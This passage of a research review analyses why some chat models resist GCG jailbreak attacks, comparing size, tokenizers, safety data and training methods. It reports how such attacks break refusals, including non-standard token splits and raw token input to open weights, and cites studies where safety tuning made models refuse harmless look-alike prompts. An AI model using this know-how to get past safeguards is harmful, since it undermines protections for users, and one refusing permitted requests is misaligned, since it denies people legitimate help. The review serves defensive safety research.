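Attack success varied much more consistently with size in the chat versions of Qwen2.5, which have safety training. Howe and colleagues ran GCG on these models from 0.5B to 14B, using harmful requests from the public test set StrongREJECT, and the attack success rate fell with every increase in size.

The attack results count only requests that a model had refused before the attack. The 0.5B model refused 56% of the requests and the 14B model 98%. Like Orca 2, the 0.5B model probably refused only the most blatant requests, yet its refusals were the easiest to break, so the count, if anything, understates the advantage of the larger models.

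Howe and colleagues attribute the consistent effect of size in the chat models to safety training, from which they think larger models learn more efficiently. That would explain why the effect was less consistent in the classifiers. But the task also differed, since the classifiers chose a label and the chat models wrote an answer, and nobody ran the same test on models of each size without safety training.

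Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked three of the same chat models with HarmBench requests, allowing ten search steps. The table shows their GCG results, with the compute needed to reach 50% risk in trillions of operations (TFLOPs). The last column shows that figure divided by the number of parameters.

| Qwen2.5 chat model | ASR within ten steps | Compute to 50% risk | Per billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
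| 0.5B | 99% | 20 TFLOPs | 40 |
| 3B | 81% | 174 TFLOPs | 58 |
| 7B | 73% | 400 TFLOPs | 57 |

Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that larger Qwen2.5 models are more resistant to GCG, citing a 20-fold rise in the compute needed for an attack between the 0.5B and 7B models. Most of that rise comes from the compute needed for each step. A step against the 7B model takes about 14 times as much compute as one against the 0.5B model, so extra steps account for a factor of only 1.4 (20 ÷ 14). Between the 3B and 7B models, total compute and the number of parameters both rise by a factor of 2.3, so extra steps account for none of the increase.

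This slightly understates the change in steps, because the totals include the compute used to judge each reply with an 8B model, which is the same whatever model is under attack. When the target is small, judging accounts for almost all the compute in an attack that uses ready-made jailbreak templates. That attack reached 50% risk on the 0.5B model after 8.2 TFLOPs, so judging one reply takes at most about 8 TFLOPs. After subtracting the compute for judging, the number of steps roughly doubles between 0.5B and 3B and then stays flat.

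In absolute terms, the figures are consistent with about one step for the smallest model and two for the others. The search has hardly begun after one step, so the figure for the 0.5B model probably reflects how often it complies without an attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues recorded the risk only after 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 steps, so a change from one step to two is the smallest they could have detected.

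The success rates are better evidence of resistance, because every model faced the same number of steps. They fall from 99% to 73% on one benchmark and from 98% to 67% on a second, which shares some of its requests with the first. Part of the drop from 0.5B to 3B must occur because the smallest model readily complies with plain requests. The gap between the 3B and 7B models is smaller, at eight points on one benchmark and 12 on the other, but it is harder to attribute to such compliance, because both models refuse more than 90% of plain requests in the tests by Howe and colleagues. However, each size is a single model, and another training run might have given a different gap.

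Templates succeeded on 99% of requests with the 0.5B model and 94% with the 7B model. The compute needed to reach 50% risk rose only 2.8-fold, compared with 20-fold for GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues take this to mean that size protects against attacks that need a lot of compute but not against those that need little. The success rates support this, but the difference in compute growth is largely due to which model does the computing. GCG does nearly all its computing on the target model, so its compute grows with the target's size, while most of the compute for templates goes to the judge. By the same rough arithmetic, templates also needed about one attempt on the smallest model and two on the largest.

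Ten steps is a very short search. Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a far longer test in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* and eventually broke all 40 open models they tried. The average number of search rounds rose steadily with model size in Qwen2.5, from about 2 at 0.5B to 56 at 32B. It rose unevenly in Qwen3 and did not rise among Llama 3 models from 1B to 8B. These figures count rounds, not computation, so the rise in Qwen2.5 isn't due to larger models needing more computation per step.

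Safety training may work better on larger models, which would explain the Qwen2.5 results. Attacks on Qwen2.5 models used as plain classifiers succeeded after similar numbers of steps at all sizes, whereas attacks on the chat models took longer the larger the model was. The attacks and tasks differed, so this evidence is suggestive at best. The Llama 3 models also had safety training but showed no sign of the same pattern, so any such benefit must depend on how the developer does the training.

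### Comparisons that change more than size

Two other studies link robustness to size on much weaker evidence. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran GCG against three models and had GPT-4o judge the replies. The attack success rate was 62.6% for Qwen2.5 0.5B, 39.9% for Llama 3.2 1B and 4.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that reasons before it answers. They conclude that the success rate falls as size increases, and suggest that larger models have a more irregular search landscape, which makes effective attack strings harder to find.

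These results can't show whether the suggestion is right, because the three models come from three companies and differ in pretraining, tokenizer and safety training as well as size. The team's second set of requests, which asked for harmful code, fits the size explanation poorly. On those, the rates for the two smaller models were 66.1% and 63.4%, a gap of about three points, compared with 23 on the first set. Xiu and colleagues also found GPT-OSS-20B the hardest to break of their 40 models. It took more rounds than any of the 32B models, which suggests that something other than its size sets it apart.

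Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, tested only Google's Gemma family, using a different model size from each generation. The attack program evolved jailbreak prompts by combining strategies such as role play and encoding, rather than by token-level search. An attack counted as successful if a judge model classified the reply as both harmful and not a refusal.

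| Model | Size | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 7B | 21.3% |
| Gemma 2 | 9B | 19.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 12B | 33.7% |
| Gemma 4 | 31B | 12.3% |

Gemma 3 did worse than the smaller Gemma 2, with and without evolved prompts, so size is not the only factor. Mitra guesses that adding image input to Gemma 3 disturbed its safety training, but changes in the training data or method would also explain the result. Gemma 4 also accepts images, yet it has the lowest rate of all. It is both the largest and the newest model, so the data cannot separate the effect of its size from that of other changes in the newer release.

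The figures are uncertain because Mitra ran the evolutionary search only three times per model, and the rate for Gemma 2 ranged from 9.7% to 30.6%. The six runs from any two models can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so even a perfect separation between the models could arise by chance one time in ten. An earlier version of the study reported significant differences and counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as a success. In November 2026, Mitra withdrew the significance claims and recounted the successes, which lowered all the rates but left Gemma 3 the most vulnerable and Gemma 4 the least. The study's one useful observation about size is that a newer and somewhat larger model from the same developer can be easier to break.

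### Why HarmBench saw no effect

The model families that Mazeika and colleagues compared in HarmBench start at 7B parameters, so their comparison could not have shown differences among smaller models. The Qwen2.5 chat models differ most clearly below 7B, where the smallest model often fails to refuse harmful requests even without an attack.

Success rates also hide differences in effort when they are close to 100%, as they were in four of the six families. If a 13B model in one of these families needed twice as many steps as the 7B model, a long enough search would still break both, and their success rates would be similar. In an extreme case, Xiu and colleagues reported a 100% success rate for every model, but the number of rounds differed nearly 30-fold between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models.

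Neither point explains Llama 2 Chat, whose rates were far from the ceiling and still barely changed with size. The reason may be that Meta trained all three sizes largely on the 70B model's answers. If larger models do learn to refuse more firmly, the 7B and 13B models were trained on refusals from a model that had already learned to do so. Nobody has tested this. A test would require versions of the 7B and 13B models trained only on their own answers.

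Newer evidence is consistent with HarmBench's broader conclusion that training matters more than size. In tests by Xiu and colleagues, the first Gemma 7B took about 55 rounds to break on average, about the same as Qwen2.5 32B, a model more than four times its size.

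## The tokenizer

Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5 32B also have different tokenizers. Gemma's has about 256,000 entries and Qwen's about 150,000, compared with 32,000 for Llama 2. Since GCG builds its strings from vocabulary entries, the vocabulary could plausibly affect how soon it succeeds.

Most developers build a vocabulary with byte-pair encoding (BPE). A program starts with single characters or bytes, finds the pair of neighboring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text, and adds the merged pair to the vocabulary. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. The tokenizer then applies these merges to new text in the order they were learned, so a given text always produces the same tokens.

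The tokenizer might affect resistance by determining how many strings an attack can search over. It might also include tokens the model rarely saw in training, or make the model's refusals depend on each word being split in a particular way.

### Vocabulary size

A vocabulary of V tokens allows V^n different strings of n tokens. Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 is four times the size of Llama 2's, so it allows about a trillion (4^20) times as many 20-token strings. But an attacker facing the smaller vocabulary can make up the difference with a slightly longer string, of n tokens, where

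n = 20 × log 128,000 ÷ log 32,000 ≈ 23

Having more possible strings doesn't make the search easier if the same share of them works. GCG tests only a sample of the possible substitutions at each step, and Ehghaghi and colleagues kept that sample the same size for every vocabulary. A larger vocabulary may still improve the quality of the sample, because GCG uses gradients to pick candidates from more tokens.

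To isolate the effect of vocabulary size, a laboratory would have to build vocabularies of several sizes from the same text, pretrain the same model with each, give all the models the same safety training and attack each for the same number of steps. With less compute, researchers could test a single finished model by barring the search from using a random half of the vocabulary and measuring how far the success rate falls. A small drop would suggest that the search had plenty of tokens to begin with.

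### Rarely trained tokens

Developers usually build the tokenizer separately from the model and on a smaller dataset. Its vocabulary can therefore include tokens that seldom or never occur in the model's training text, so training barely adjusts their embeddings. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) note that a prompt containing one of these tokens can lead to false or garbled output, which is why people call them glitch tokens. The paper adds that such tokens might make safeguards easier to get around by pushing the model outside the range of inputs it was trained on.

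Geiping and colleagues (2024), in *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, noticed glitch tokens recurring in the strings their searches produced, and blamed poor oversight of how developers build tokenizers. The searches might have done just as well without these tokens, however. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) reports that many of the tokens that weakened refusals were very common in training data, and attributes their effect to the contexts in which the models had seen them.

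Changing only the tokenizer can change the number of glitch tokens. *MUTANT* (2025) compares two 1B models with the same design, whose tokenizers were trained on the same text and had vocabularies of similar size. The first 90% of each vocabulary was identical, but one tokenizer filled the rest with more pieces of words and the other with multi-word phrases. The model with the phrases had far fewer tokens whose embeddings resembled those of dummy tokens that never appeared in training. An experiment could give a pair like this the same safety training and test whether GCG needs more steps against the model with fewer glitch tokens.

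A model's glitch tokens don't depend only on its tokenizer. The Llama 2 models all use the same tokenizer, but they have only 1,070 glitch tokens in common, about a third, according to *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024).

### One text, many splits

Llama 3's tokenizer splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", but its vocabulary also allows "peng" and "uin". The number of possible splits grows exponentially with the length of the text, and ordinary training uses only the standard one.

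In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of randomly varying how text is split into tokens during training. They started from StochasTok, an existing method that repeatedly replaces a token with two smaller ones from the vocabulary. StochasTok favors some splits over others and can't reach all of them. For instance, it can't divide "revolution" into "re", "vol" and "ution", because it would first have to produce "revol" or "volution", and neither is a token. The team therefore wrote two alternatives that sample uniformly from all the splits with a given number of cuts.

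They varied the split in three kinds of learning:

- Pretraining, with a 50-million-parameter model that they trained from scratch.
- Supervised fine-tuning, with that model and with public versions of GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and Gemma that had between 0.6 and 1.5 billion parameters.
- In-context learning, in which Llama 8B saw solved examples in its prompt and its parameters stayed fixed.

The main task was answering multiple-choice questions about the letters in words, such as which of four words contains the most b's. After conventional fine-tuning, Llama 1B got 94.0% right with the standard split. With random splits, its accuracy fell by 29.8 percentage points, to about 64%. When fine-tuning included one extra cut for every two tokens, random splits lowered accuracy by less than one point, and accuracy on the standard split stayed about the same.

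Steger and colleagues then searched for the split of each question most likely to produce a wrong answer. Accuracy fell to 6.1% for the conventionally fine-tuned model, but only to 69.6% for one fine-tuned on evenly drawn splits.

Varying the split in pretraining alone gave only mild protection, and it made the small model noticeably worse at predicting normally split text. Varying the splits in in-context examples also helped somewhat. Random splits lowered Llama 8B's score by 13.6 points when its ten solved examples had the standard split, and by 5.9 points when they had varied splits.

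The team also derived an upper limit on how far a change in tokens can move the output of a simplified one-layer model. The limit is proportional to

‖W‖ × √k

where ‖W‖ measures the size of the embedding weights and k is the number of token positions that change. The first factor gives some reason to regularize embeddings in continuous adversarial training. For changes of split, the limit is looser than it looks. The proof assumes that one token replaces another in the same position, whereas an extra cut also moves every later token along by one, so a single cut can change many positions.

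The 29.8-point loss is probably not typical of chat models. Questions about letters are unusually sensitive to how the tokenizer splits words, and on six benchmarks with more ordinary questions, random splits lowered Llama 8B's scores by between 2 and 7 points. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 20 benchmarks with random splits. Qwen2.5 kept 93% of its normal performance, Llama 3.1 kept 88% and OLMo 2 kept 73%. Base models did much worse, and most of the improvement came with SFT. Both kinds of model seem to treat unusual splits as misspellings, but base models imitate the misspellings while chat models answer normally.

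The attacks by Steger and colleagues changed how the tokenizer split a question but left its text alone, whereas GCG adds new text. None of their attacks searched for a way past refusals. Their results show that a model can learn to cope with unusual splits, but not that it would then resist GCG strings. It might if those strings depend on exact combinations of tokens. Jain and colleagues (2023) started from that hypothesis in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, where they tried breaking up the tokens of incoming prompts as a defense. A direct test would fine-tune two copies of one base model on the same safety data, one with standard splits and one with varied splits, and run GCG against both.

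There is more direct evidence that refusals depend on the standard split. Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) found in *Adversarial Tokenization* that Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 models refused harmful requests less reliably when the same text was split into tokens in a non-standard way. They think pretraining covers enough text for a model to learn to understand unusual splits, while safety training is too small for refusals to carry over to them. The finding by Zheng and colleagues makes this more worrying, because SFT seems to teach models to answer oddly split text without necessarily teaching them to refuse harmful requests split that way.

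Geh and colleagues suggest building safety into pretraining. Steger and colleagues' fine-tuning results suggest that varying how the safety data is split into tokens could also help and take less compute, but they didn't train or test refusals. A company that serves a model online can avoid the problem by accepting only text and splitting it the standard way. This doesn't help once the weights are public, because anyone running the model can feed it tokens directly.

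### Swapping the tokenizer

The closest thing to a controlled swap comes from Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*. They pretrained 14 models of about a billion parameters each, with the same design, the same sources of text in five languages and the same starting values, including identical starting embeddings for any token that two vocabularies shared. Each model had a different existing tokenizer. The team asked simple questions that most of the models could answer, then asked them again with everyday changes such as typos, missing accents and unusual characters. They measured the relative loss of accuracy:

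(accuracy on original questions − accuracy on changed questions) ÷ accuracy on original questions

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| ByT5 (single bytes) | 259 | 22% |
| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 17% |
| Llama 3.2 | about 128,000 | 26% |
| XGLM | about 256,000 | 22% |
| Aya | about 256,000 | 26% |

The tokenizer affects how well a model copes with messy text, but vocabulary size doesn't predict how tokenizers rank. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that TokenMonster did best because it tends to represent a word the same way wherever it appears, while many tokenizers treat a word with a space before it as a different token. Model size mattered little here. Three models with the Llama 3.2 tokenizer, from 300 million to 7 billion parameters, lost 26%, 26% and 22%.

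Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, which is about 100 gigabytes of text for the byte-level model and 471 gigabytes for the one with Gemma 2's tokenizer. The team retrained four models on equal amounts of text and concluded that this difference didn't explain the results. A bigger limitation for studying refusals is that these base models have no safety training, and the questions were changed with ordinary noise rather than edits optimized to cause failure.

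No study seems to have swapped tokenizers between otherwise identical chat models with safety training, or to have run a search against the refusals of a byte-level model. The byte-level test would be especially informative. Such a model gives the search at most a few hundred substitutions per position, has few rarely trained tokens, and can split a text in only one way. If GCG broke it as quickly as an ordinary model with the same safety training, the tokenizer would look unimportant on all three counts. (The attack string would have to be longer, since it takes about 37 bytes to match the number of possible strings that 20 Llama 2 tokens allow.)

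The 14 models are public, so much of the expensive work is already done. Someone could give them all the same safety training and then attack them, although 1B models may not refuse very reliably. One model per tokenizer would also be too few, because a small gap between models could come from the chance differences between pretraining runs that Chang and colleagues found.

### Models that share a tokenizer

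Llama 2 7B Chat and Vicuna 7B use the same tokenizer, so the tokenizer can't explain why GCG breaks Vicuna so much more often. The gap in GCG's success rate between these two models is slightly wider than the gap between Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct, which use different tokenizers. Training differences can therefore produce a gap as large as the Mistral one, though this doesn't prove that they caused it.

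Resistance to attack also varies within other groups of models that share a tokenizer. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned three models from the Llama 2 7B base and ran GCG against them. After 100 steps, GCG had raised the attack success rate by at least 40 points on each of the three, but not at all on Llama 2 7B Chat or on Starling 7B, a preference-trained model with a different tokenizer. Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked Tulu 3 at four stages of its training, which all use the same tokenizer, and the success rate within ten steps ranged from 31% to 100%.

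A model with a large vocabulary can still resist token-level optimization attacks well. Gemma 7B's vocabulary is about eight times the size of Llama 2's, yet it was among the harder models to break in the tests by Xiu and colleagues.

These comparisons don't rule out a smaller effect. Llama 2 Chat might be somewhat easier or harder to break with another tokenizer, which can't be determined by comparing models that share the same one. The tokenizer could also matter more for models with weak safety training, but attack success rates on many of them are too close to 100% for a difference to be visible.

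A shared tokenizer is neither necessary nor sufficient for an attack to transfer. Two models with the same tokenizer receive a string as the same tokens, but Meade and colleagues found that strings optimized on Llama 2 7B Chat fail on the 13B version. They also found that some strings optimized on Vicuna work on MPT 7B Chat, which has a different tokenizer.

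## The amount and coverage of safety data

Meta had roughly 100,000 safety examples for tuning Llama 2 Chat, while LMSYS collected none for Vicuna. The tokenizer and pretraining can't explain why GCG breaks Vicuna so much more often, so the amount of safety data is an obvious candidate. But amount is only one of three things that can differ:

- Volume: how many examples show or reward refusing.
- Coverage: which harms the examples concern, and what form the requests take.
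- Timing: whether the model sees them during pretraining or afterwards.

Few experiments vary the amount, coverage, or timing of safety data separately. Developers who add refusal examples usually cover more topics too, and those who start safety training earlier have time for more examples.

### From a hundred refusals to a hundred thousand

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested small amounts of safety data. They fine-tuned Meta's first LLaMA 7B on 20,000 general instructions plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples, each pairing a harmful instruction with a reply from GPT-3.5, usually a refusal. Without any safety examples, the model gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions that the team checked by hand. Average harmfulness, as scored by a separate model, began to fall with 100 examples and was much lower with 500 to 1,000. Scores on general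 benchmarks barely changed. LLaMA 13B and another 7B model, Falcon, showed the same pattern.

Touvron and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a much larger scale. They kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and trained six versions of Llama 2 with 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the safety examples. As the share of safety examples grew, the average safety score rose and the worst replies gradually disappeared, while the average helpfulness score stayed constant.

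The right amount of safety data also seems to depend on the model's size. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that 8B models needed a higher proportion of safety data than 70B models to reach similar safety. This fits Howe and colleagues' suggestion that larger models learn more efficiently from safety training.

None of these experiments included a token-level attack. Bianchi and colleagues tested only plain requests, and expected expert attackers to bypass their models' safeguards. Meta's test prompts for Llama 2 included adversarial ones, but people wrote them, and Meta's own reward models scored the replies. The Llama 3 experiment counted replies that broke Meta's safety policy.

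### Does refusing plain requests predict resistance?

To get from these results to GCG takes an argument like this:

1. Training on more refusals makes a model refuse more plain harmful requests.
2. A model that refuses more plain harmful requests also holds out better against optimized strings.
3. So training on more refusals makes a model more resistant to token-level attacks.

The experiments support the first step, but the second is weak. In a counterexample from HarmBench, Vicuna 7B refused more plain requests than Orca 2 7B, yet GCG succeeded against Vicuna far more often. In a more extreme case, Kim and colleagues trained models to avoid the word "purple". The models obeyed the rule on every ordinary question, but GCG still made them break it.

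Meade and colleagues compared models' safety on plain harmful requests with their resistance to GCG. On five sets of plain requests, three models fine-tuned from the Llama 2 base, one of them on the data from Bianchi and colleagues, appeared almost as safe as models with preference training. One of the three gave fewer harmful answers on average than the preference-trained Starling 7B. Yet GCG quickly broke all three and at first made no progress against Starling.

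Results on plain requests can't show whether more safety data helps a model resist GCG. Once a model refuses every plain request, a test made of such requests can't measure any further improvement, even if additional examples are still making the refusals firmer.

### Which harms, and in what form

Meta planned the coverage of its safety data for Llama 2 by topic and by way of asking. The topics fell into three broad groups: criminal activities, hateful or harmful activities, and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine and law. The ways of asking included appeals to authority, tricks such as misspelling, and languages other than English.

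Safety data needs to vary the form of requests as well as their topics. Bianchi and colleagues trained some models on harmful questions, some on the same questions rewritten as instructions, and some on an even mixture. The models trained only on questions complied with harmful instructions more often than the other two groups. Since a change of grammar can weaken refusals, it is unsurprising that adding a string of gibberish can also weaken them.

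Llama 2 Chat resists GCG strings without having trained on any, so direct exposure to them can't explain its resistance. The most similar examples in its safety data are probably misspelled prompts. Training on requests in many unusual forms might teach a model to recognize harmful requests regardless of form, but no published experiment seems to have tested this by removing one form from the safety data and then running GCG.

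### Safety data in pretraining

A model sees far more text in pretraining than in any later stage, so safety data introduced there could be both earlier and broader. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tried this with models of 1.7 billion parameters and a training corpus of 600 billion tokens. They scored web text for harm from 0 to 5 and used the harmful text to produce three kinds of safer material:

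- About 100 billion tokens of rewritten text that kept the facts and explained the dangers.
- Dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, made from text that scored 4 or 5.
- "Moral education", which turned those dialogues into articles about why the requests were harmful.

All the models were then instruction-tuned on data that included the same public safety datasets. Afterward, they refused nearly all plain harmful requests, regardless of their pretraining. Differences appeared only when the team fine-tuned the models again, on school mathematics problems. Harmless training like this tends to weaken refusals.

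| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text scored 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten harmful text added | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| With moral education added | 20.0% |

Filtering alone appeared to make the model less safe. Maini and colleagues attribute this to the model never having seen harmful material and so not having learned how to respond to it. Touvron and colleagues had similarly noticed that models pretrained on less filtered text needed fewer safety examples later. Chang and colleagues found that failure rates vary considerably between pretraining runs on the same data, so a five-point gap between two models could be chance. The 24-point fall from the second row to the last is much harder to attribute to chance.

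The team reduced the rate to 8.4% with two further measures. During pretraining, they scattered a warning tag through harmful passages. When the finished model wrote a reply, a procedure called SafeBeam tracked several candidate continuations and dropped those most likely to lead to the tag.

Those percentages measure how well refusals survive more training, not how well they withstand a token-level search. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested resistance to search. The researchers pretrained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens, introducing the safety material at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Before the safety material was introduced, each model saw only text that the filters had passed as safe. The researchers later tuned all four models with the same safety data and ran GCG against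 each for 500 steps.

With ordinary decoding, starting safety training earlier in pretraining made no noticeable difference to GCG's success. An earlier start also means more safety data, so this is the closest thing on record to an experiment on how the amount of safety data affects resistance to GCG. The amount ranged from none to a full pretraining run. However, every model was later trained to refuse, so the experiment only tested the effect of safety data added to that training.

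With SafeBeam, models that first saw safety data 20% or 60% of the way through training resisted GCG better than models that saw it from the start or never, so more safety data was not consistently better in this setting either. Sam and colleagues describe a GCG search that targeted only the model, not SafeBeam, so an attack adapted to SafeBeam might have done better.

A simple classifier separated safe from harmful text more accurately when it used activations from models trained on the safety data from the beginning, especially when that data included the warning tags. So a model can evidently represent harm more clearly without refusing more firmly under attack.

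Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, divided pretraining text into passages of up to about 100 words and labelled each one "safe" or "unsafe", adding a category of harm to the unsafe ones. The label came right after the passage, and they followed each "unsafe" label with a marker that ends the text. They used the same format in later fine-tuning, so the model labels the request, labels its own reply as it writes, and stops after an "unsafe" label.

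Li and colleagues pretrained a 1.7B model this way on 100 billion tokens and compared it with an ordinary model that had safety data only in fine-tuning and with SafeLM, the public model from Maini and colleagues. All three almost never complied with plain harmful requests. GCG often succeeded against the ordinary model and SafeLM, and succeeded least often against the model with verdicts. SafeLM had six times as much pretraining text and different fine-tuning, so its result can't be compared closely with the others. It does show that a model with safety data in both pretraining and fine-tuning can refuse almost all plain harmful requests and still be vulnerable to GCG.

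To test timing more cleanly, the team trained another version with verdicts only in fine-tuning. The version that also had them in pretraining resisted attacks better at all four sizes, from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. It also recognized 91% of unsafe replies, compared with 80% for the fine-tuning-only version. Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to the much wider range of text in pretraining. If they are right, coverage contributes as much as timing. GCG was designed for models that begin their reply immediately, so the advantage may shrink against an attack designed to account for the verdicts.

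They also built a toy world to find out why filtering falls short. A small model learned which invented drugs cause which effects, but saw no text recommending drugs to cause dangerous effects. When an attacker supplied the start of the reply, the model answered 30.6% of requests for such drugs because it could infer the answers from the drug effects it had learned. Removing every mention of dangerous effects from the training data nearly eliminated these answers, but lowered accuracy on legitimate questions from 73% to 54%.

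### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so any gain in safety has to be judged alongside refusals of harmless requests. Bianchi and colleagues trained a LLaMA 7B model with 2,000 safety examples, and it responded too cautiously to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, such as a question about killing weeds. Touvron and colleagues found false refusals on only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, even with all their safety data. The rate was much higher on 210 borderline prompts, which included a request for a recipe for a sweet called "Christmas Crack". Safety examples made up about a tenth of the training mix in both cases, so the difference probably has more to do with the test prompts than with the share of safety data.

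Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) show in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* how large the downside can be. They had Llama 3 8B Instruct answer each of 5,000 ordinary-language jailbreak prompts 64 times and kept the 2,388 prompts that worked sometimes but not always. They then fine-tuned the model on half of these, paired with its own safe replies. They also trained some versions on an equal number of harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks.

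| Training added to Llama 3 8B | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless look-alikes refused | Plain harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Hardest half and look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random half and look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

The next column shows that the drop from 11.5% to 2.1% came mostly from the model learning to refuse anything that resembled a jailbreak. On the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the same training raised refusal of prompts that only look like jailbreaks to 90% or more. The last two rows have the same number of examples and differ only in which jailbreaks Gupta and colleagues chose. The harder jailbreaks gave more protection but also more refusals of look-alikes, so choosing them may have made the model more cautious rather than better at telling the two apart.

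*Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) recommends leaving ordinary examples out of safety training, because every mixture that included them left models easier to attack. On attack success alone, the results of Gupta and colleagues support this advice, since adding look-alikes raised the attack success rate by 2 to 6 points. A developer who followed the advice could end up with a model like the one in the second row of the table.

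Changing the form of the safety examples may be a better way to reduce false refusals than changing their number. In *Think Before Refusal* (2025), researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on safety data in which a growing share of the examples included reflection on whether the request was harmful. False refusals fell as that share rose from 0% to 100%, with no loss of safety. Safety data in pretraining also seems to do little harm to helpfulness. Sam and colleagues found that introducing it early slightly reduced refusals of harmless requests under ordinary decoding, and Li and colleagues saw no general loss of helpfulness from their verdicts.

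No fine-tuning study here measured both false refusals and resistance to GCG as the amount of safety data changed. A model might therefore resist GCG strings because it has learned to refuse strange-looking input in general, including garbled but harmless messages.

### How far the record allows a verdict on volume

Developers rarely publish how much safety data they used, so nobody can plot GCG's success against the amount of safety data across released models. Llama 2 is an exception, but it differs from Vicuna in more than the amount of safety data. Baichuan 2 shows that a large safety effort does not guarantee resistance to GCG.

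The evidence shows that a few hundred refusals are not enough. They teach a model to turn down plain requests, but GCG still breaks it quickly. Whether 100,000 refusals would do better remains unknown, because the largest set that Bianchi and colleagues tried was a fiftieth the size of Meta's. The pretraining results from Sam and colleagues are evidence against the idea that quantity alone helps, but text about harm in pretraining may not have the same effect as refusals in fine-tuning.

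Meta could have tested how the amount of safety data affects resistance to GCG by running the attack on its six versions of Llama 2, each trained with a different amount of it. Outsiders can't run that test because Meta released only the finished models, but they could run a similar one by retraining Tulu 3 with 1%, 10% and 100% of its public safety data. They would need several training runs at each amount to account for chance, and a set of harmless but strange-looking prompts to identify models that refuse anything unusual.

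## Imitation, preference optimization and reinforcement learning

Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna differ in how they were trained to refuse, as well as in the number of refusals in their training data. LMSYS trained Vicuna only to imitate answers. Meta followed imitation with RLHF, which makes bad answers less probable and good ones more probable. If this difference explained why GCG succeeds so much less often against Llama 2 Chat, developers could gain much of the protection by changing their training method, without collecting a hundred thousand extra examples.

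### What each method rewards

In SFT, the developer supplies a prompt x and a good reply, and training minimizes

SFT loss = −log p(good | x)

where p(good | x) is the probability that the model writes exactly that reply. For a harmful request, the good reply is a refusal. The loss falls as the refusal becomes more probable, but it doesn't depend on how the model spreads the remaining probability over other replies.

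DPO adds a bad reply to the same prompt. With p₀ for the probabilities before DPO began, the loss is

DPO loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(good | x) ÷ p₀(good | x)) − log(p(bad | x) ÷ p₀(bad | x))])

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, often 0.1. When training starts, the model hasn't changed yet, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. To reduce the loss to 0.31 with β at 0.1, training has to make the good reply about 22,000 times more probable relative to the bad one than it was at the start. DPO therefore keeps increasing the good reply's probability relative to the bad one's long after the model has stopped giving the bad one.

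RLHF has no fixed pair of replies. The model writes its own, a reward model scores them, and training maximizes

average reward − β × (drift away from the starting model)

In reinforcement learning, a harmful reply becomes less likely when the model produces it and receives a low reward. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) scored replies with an automatic moderation tool. A reply to a harmful request earned the full reward of 1 if the tool's harm scores were all below 0.1, and otherwise 1 minus the highest score. An empty reply would also earn the full reward. When the team trained the model only on harmful prompts, its replies became shorter and it declined to explain how to shoot a goal in football. Adding harmless prompts, with a separate reward for helpfulness, reduced the problem.

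### Why a penalty might help

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues argue in *SecAlign* (2024) that imitation does not fully specify the training goal. A classifier with two labels must make one less probable to make the other more probable, but a language model with a vocabulary of V tokens can write V^L different replies of L tokens, so making one reply more probable has little effect on any particular alternative. A model can therefore learn to favor a refusal while the harmful answer remains one of the more probable alternatives.

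GCG works by making a compliant opening more probable, so the attack should be harder if training has already made that opening very improbable. In models that Chen and colleagues trained to ignore malicious instructions, the average log probability of a reply that followed those instructions fell to about −140 with SFT and about −300 with DPO, while the desired reply was no less probable with DPO than with SFT. These figures cover whole replies, but GCG needs to raise the probability of only the first few words. If most of the fall came from later words, the search would be hardly any harder.

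A weakness of DPO is that its loss depends only on the relative probability of the two replies, so it can fall even when both become less probable, as long as the bad one's probability drops faster. The model could then shift probability to a third reply that nobody has checked. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) argues that DPO is inadequate for teaching refusals and leaves models open to attack strings. It proposes training refusal directly and removing harmful knowledge.

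### Imitation-trained models under a long search

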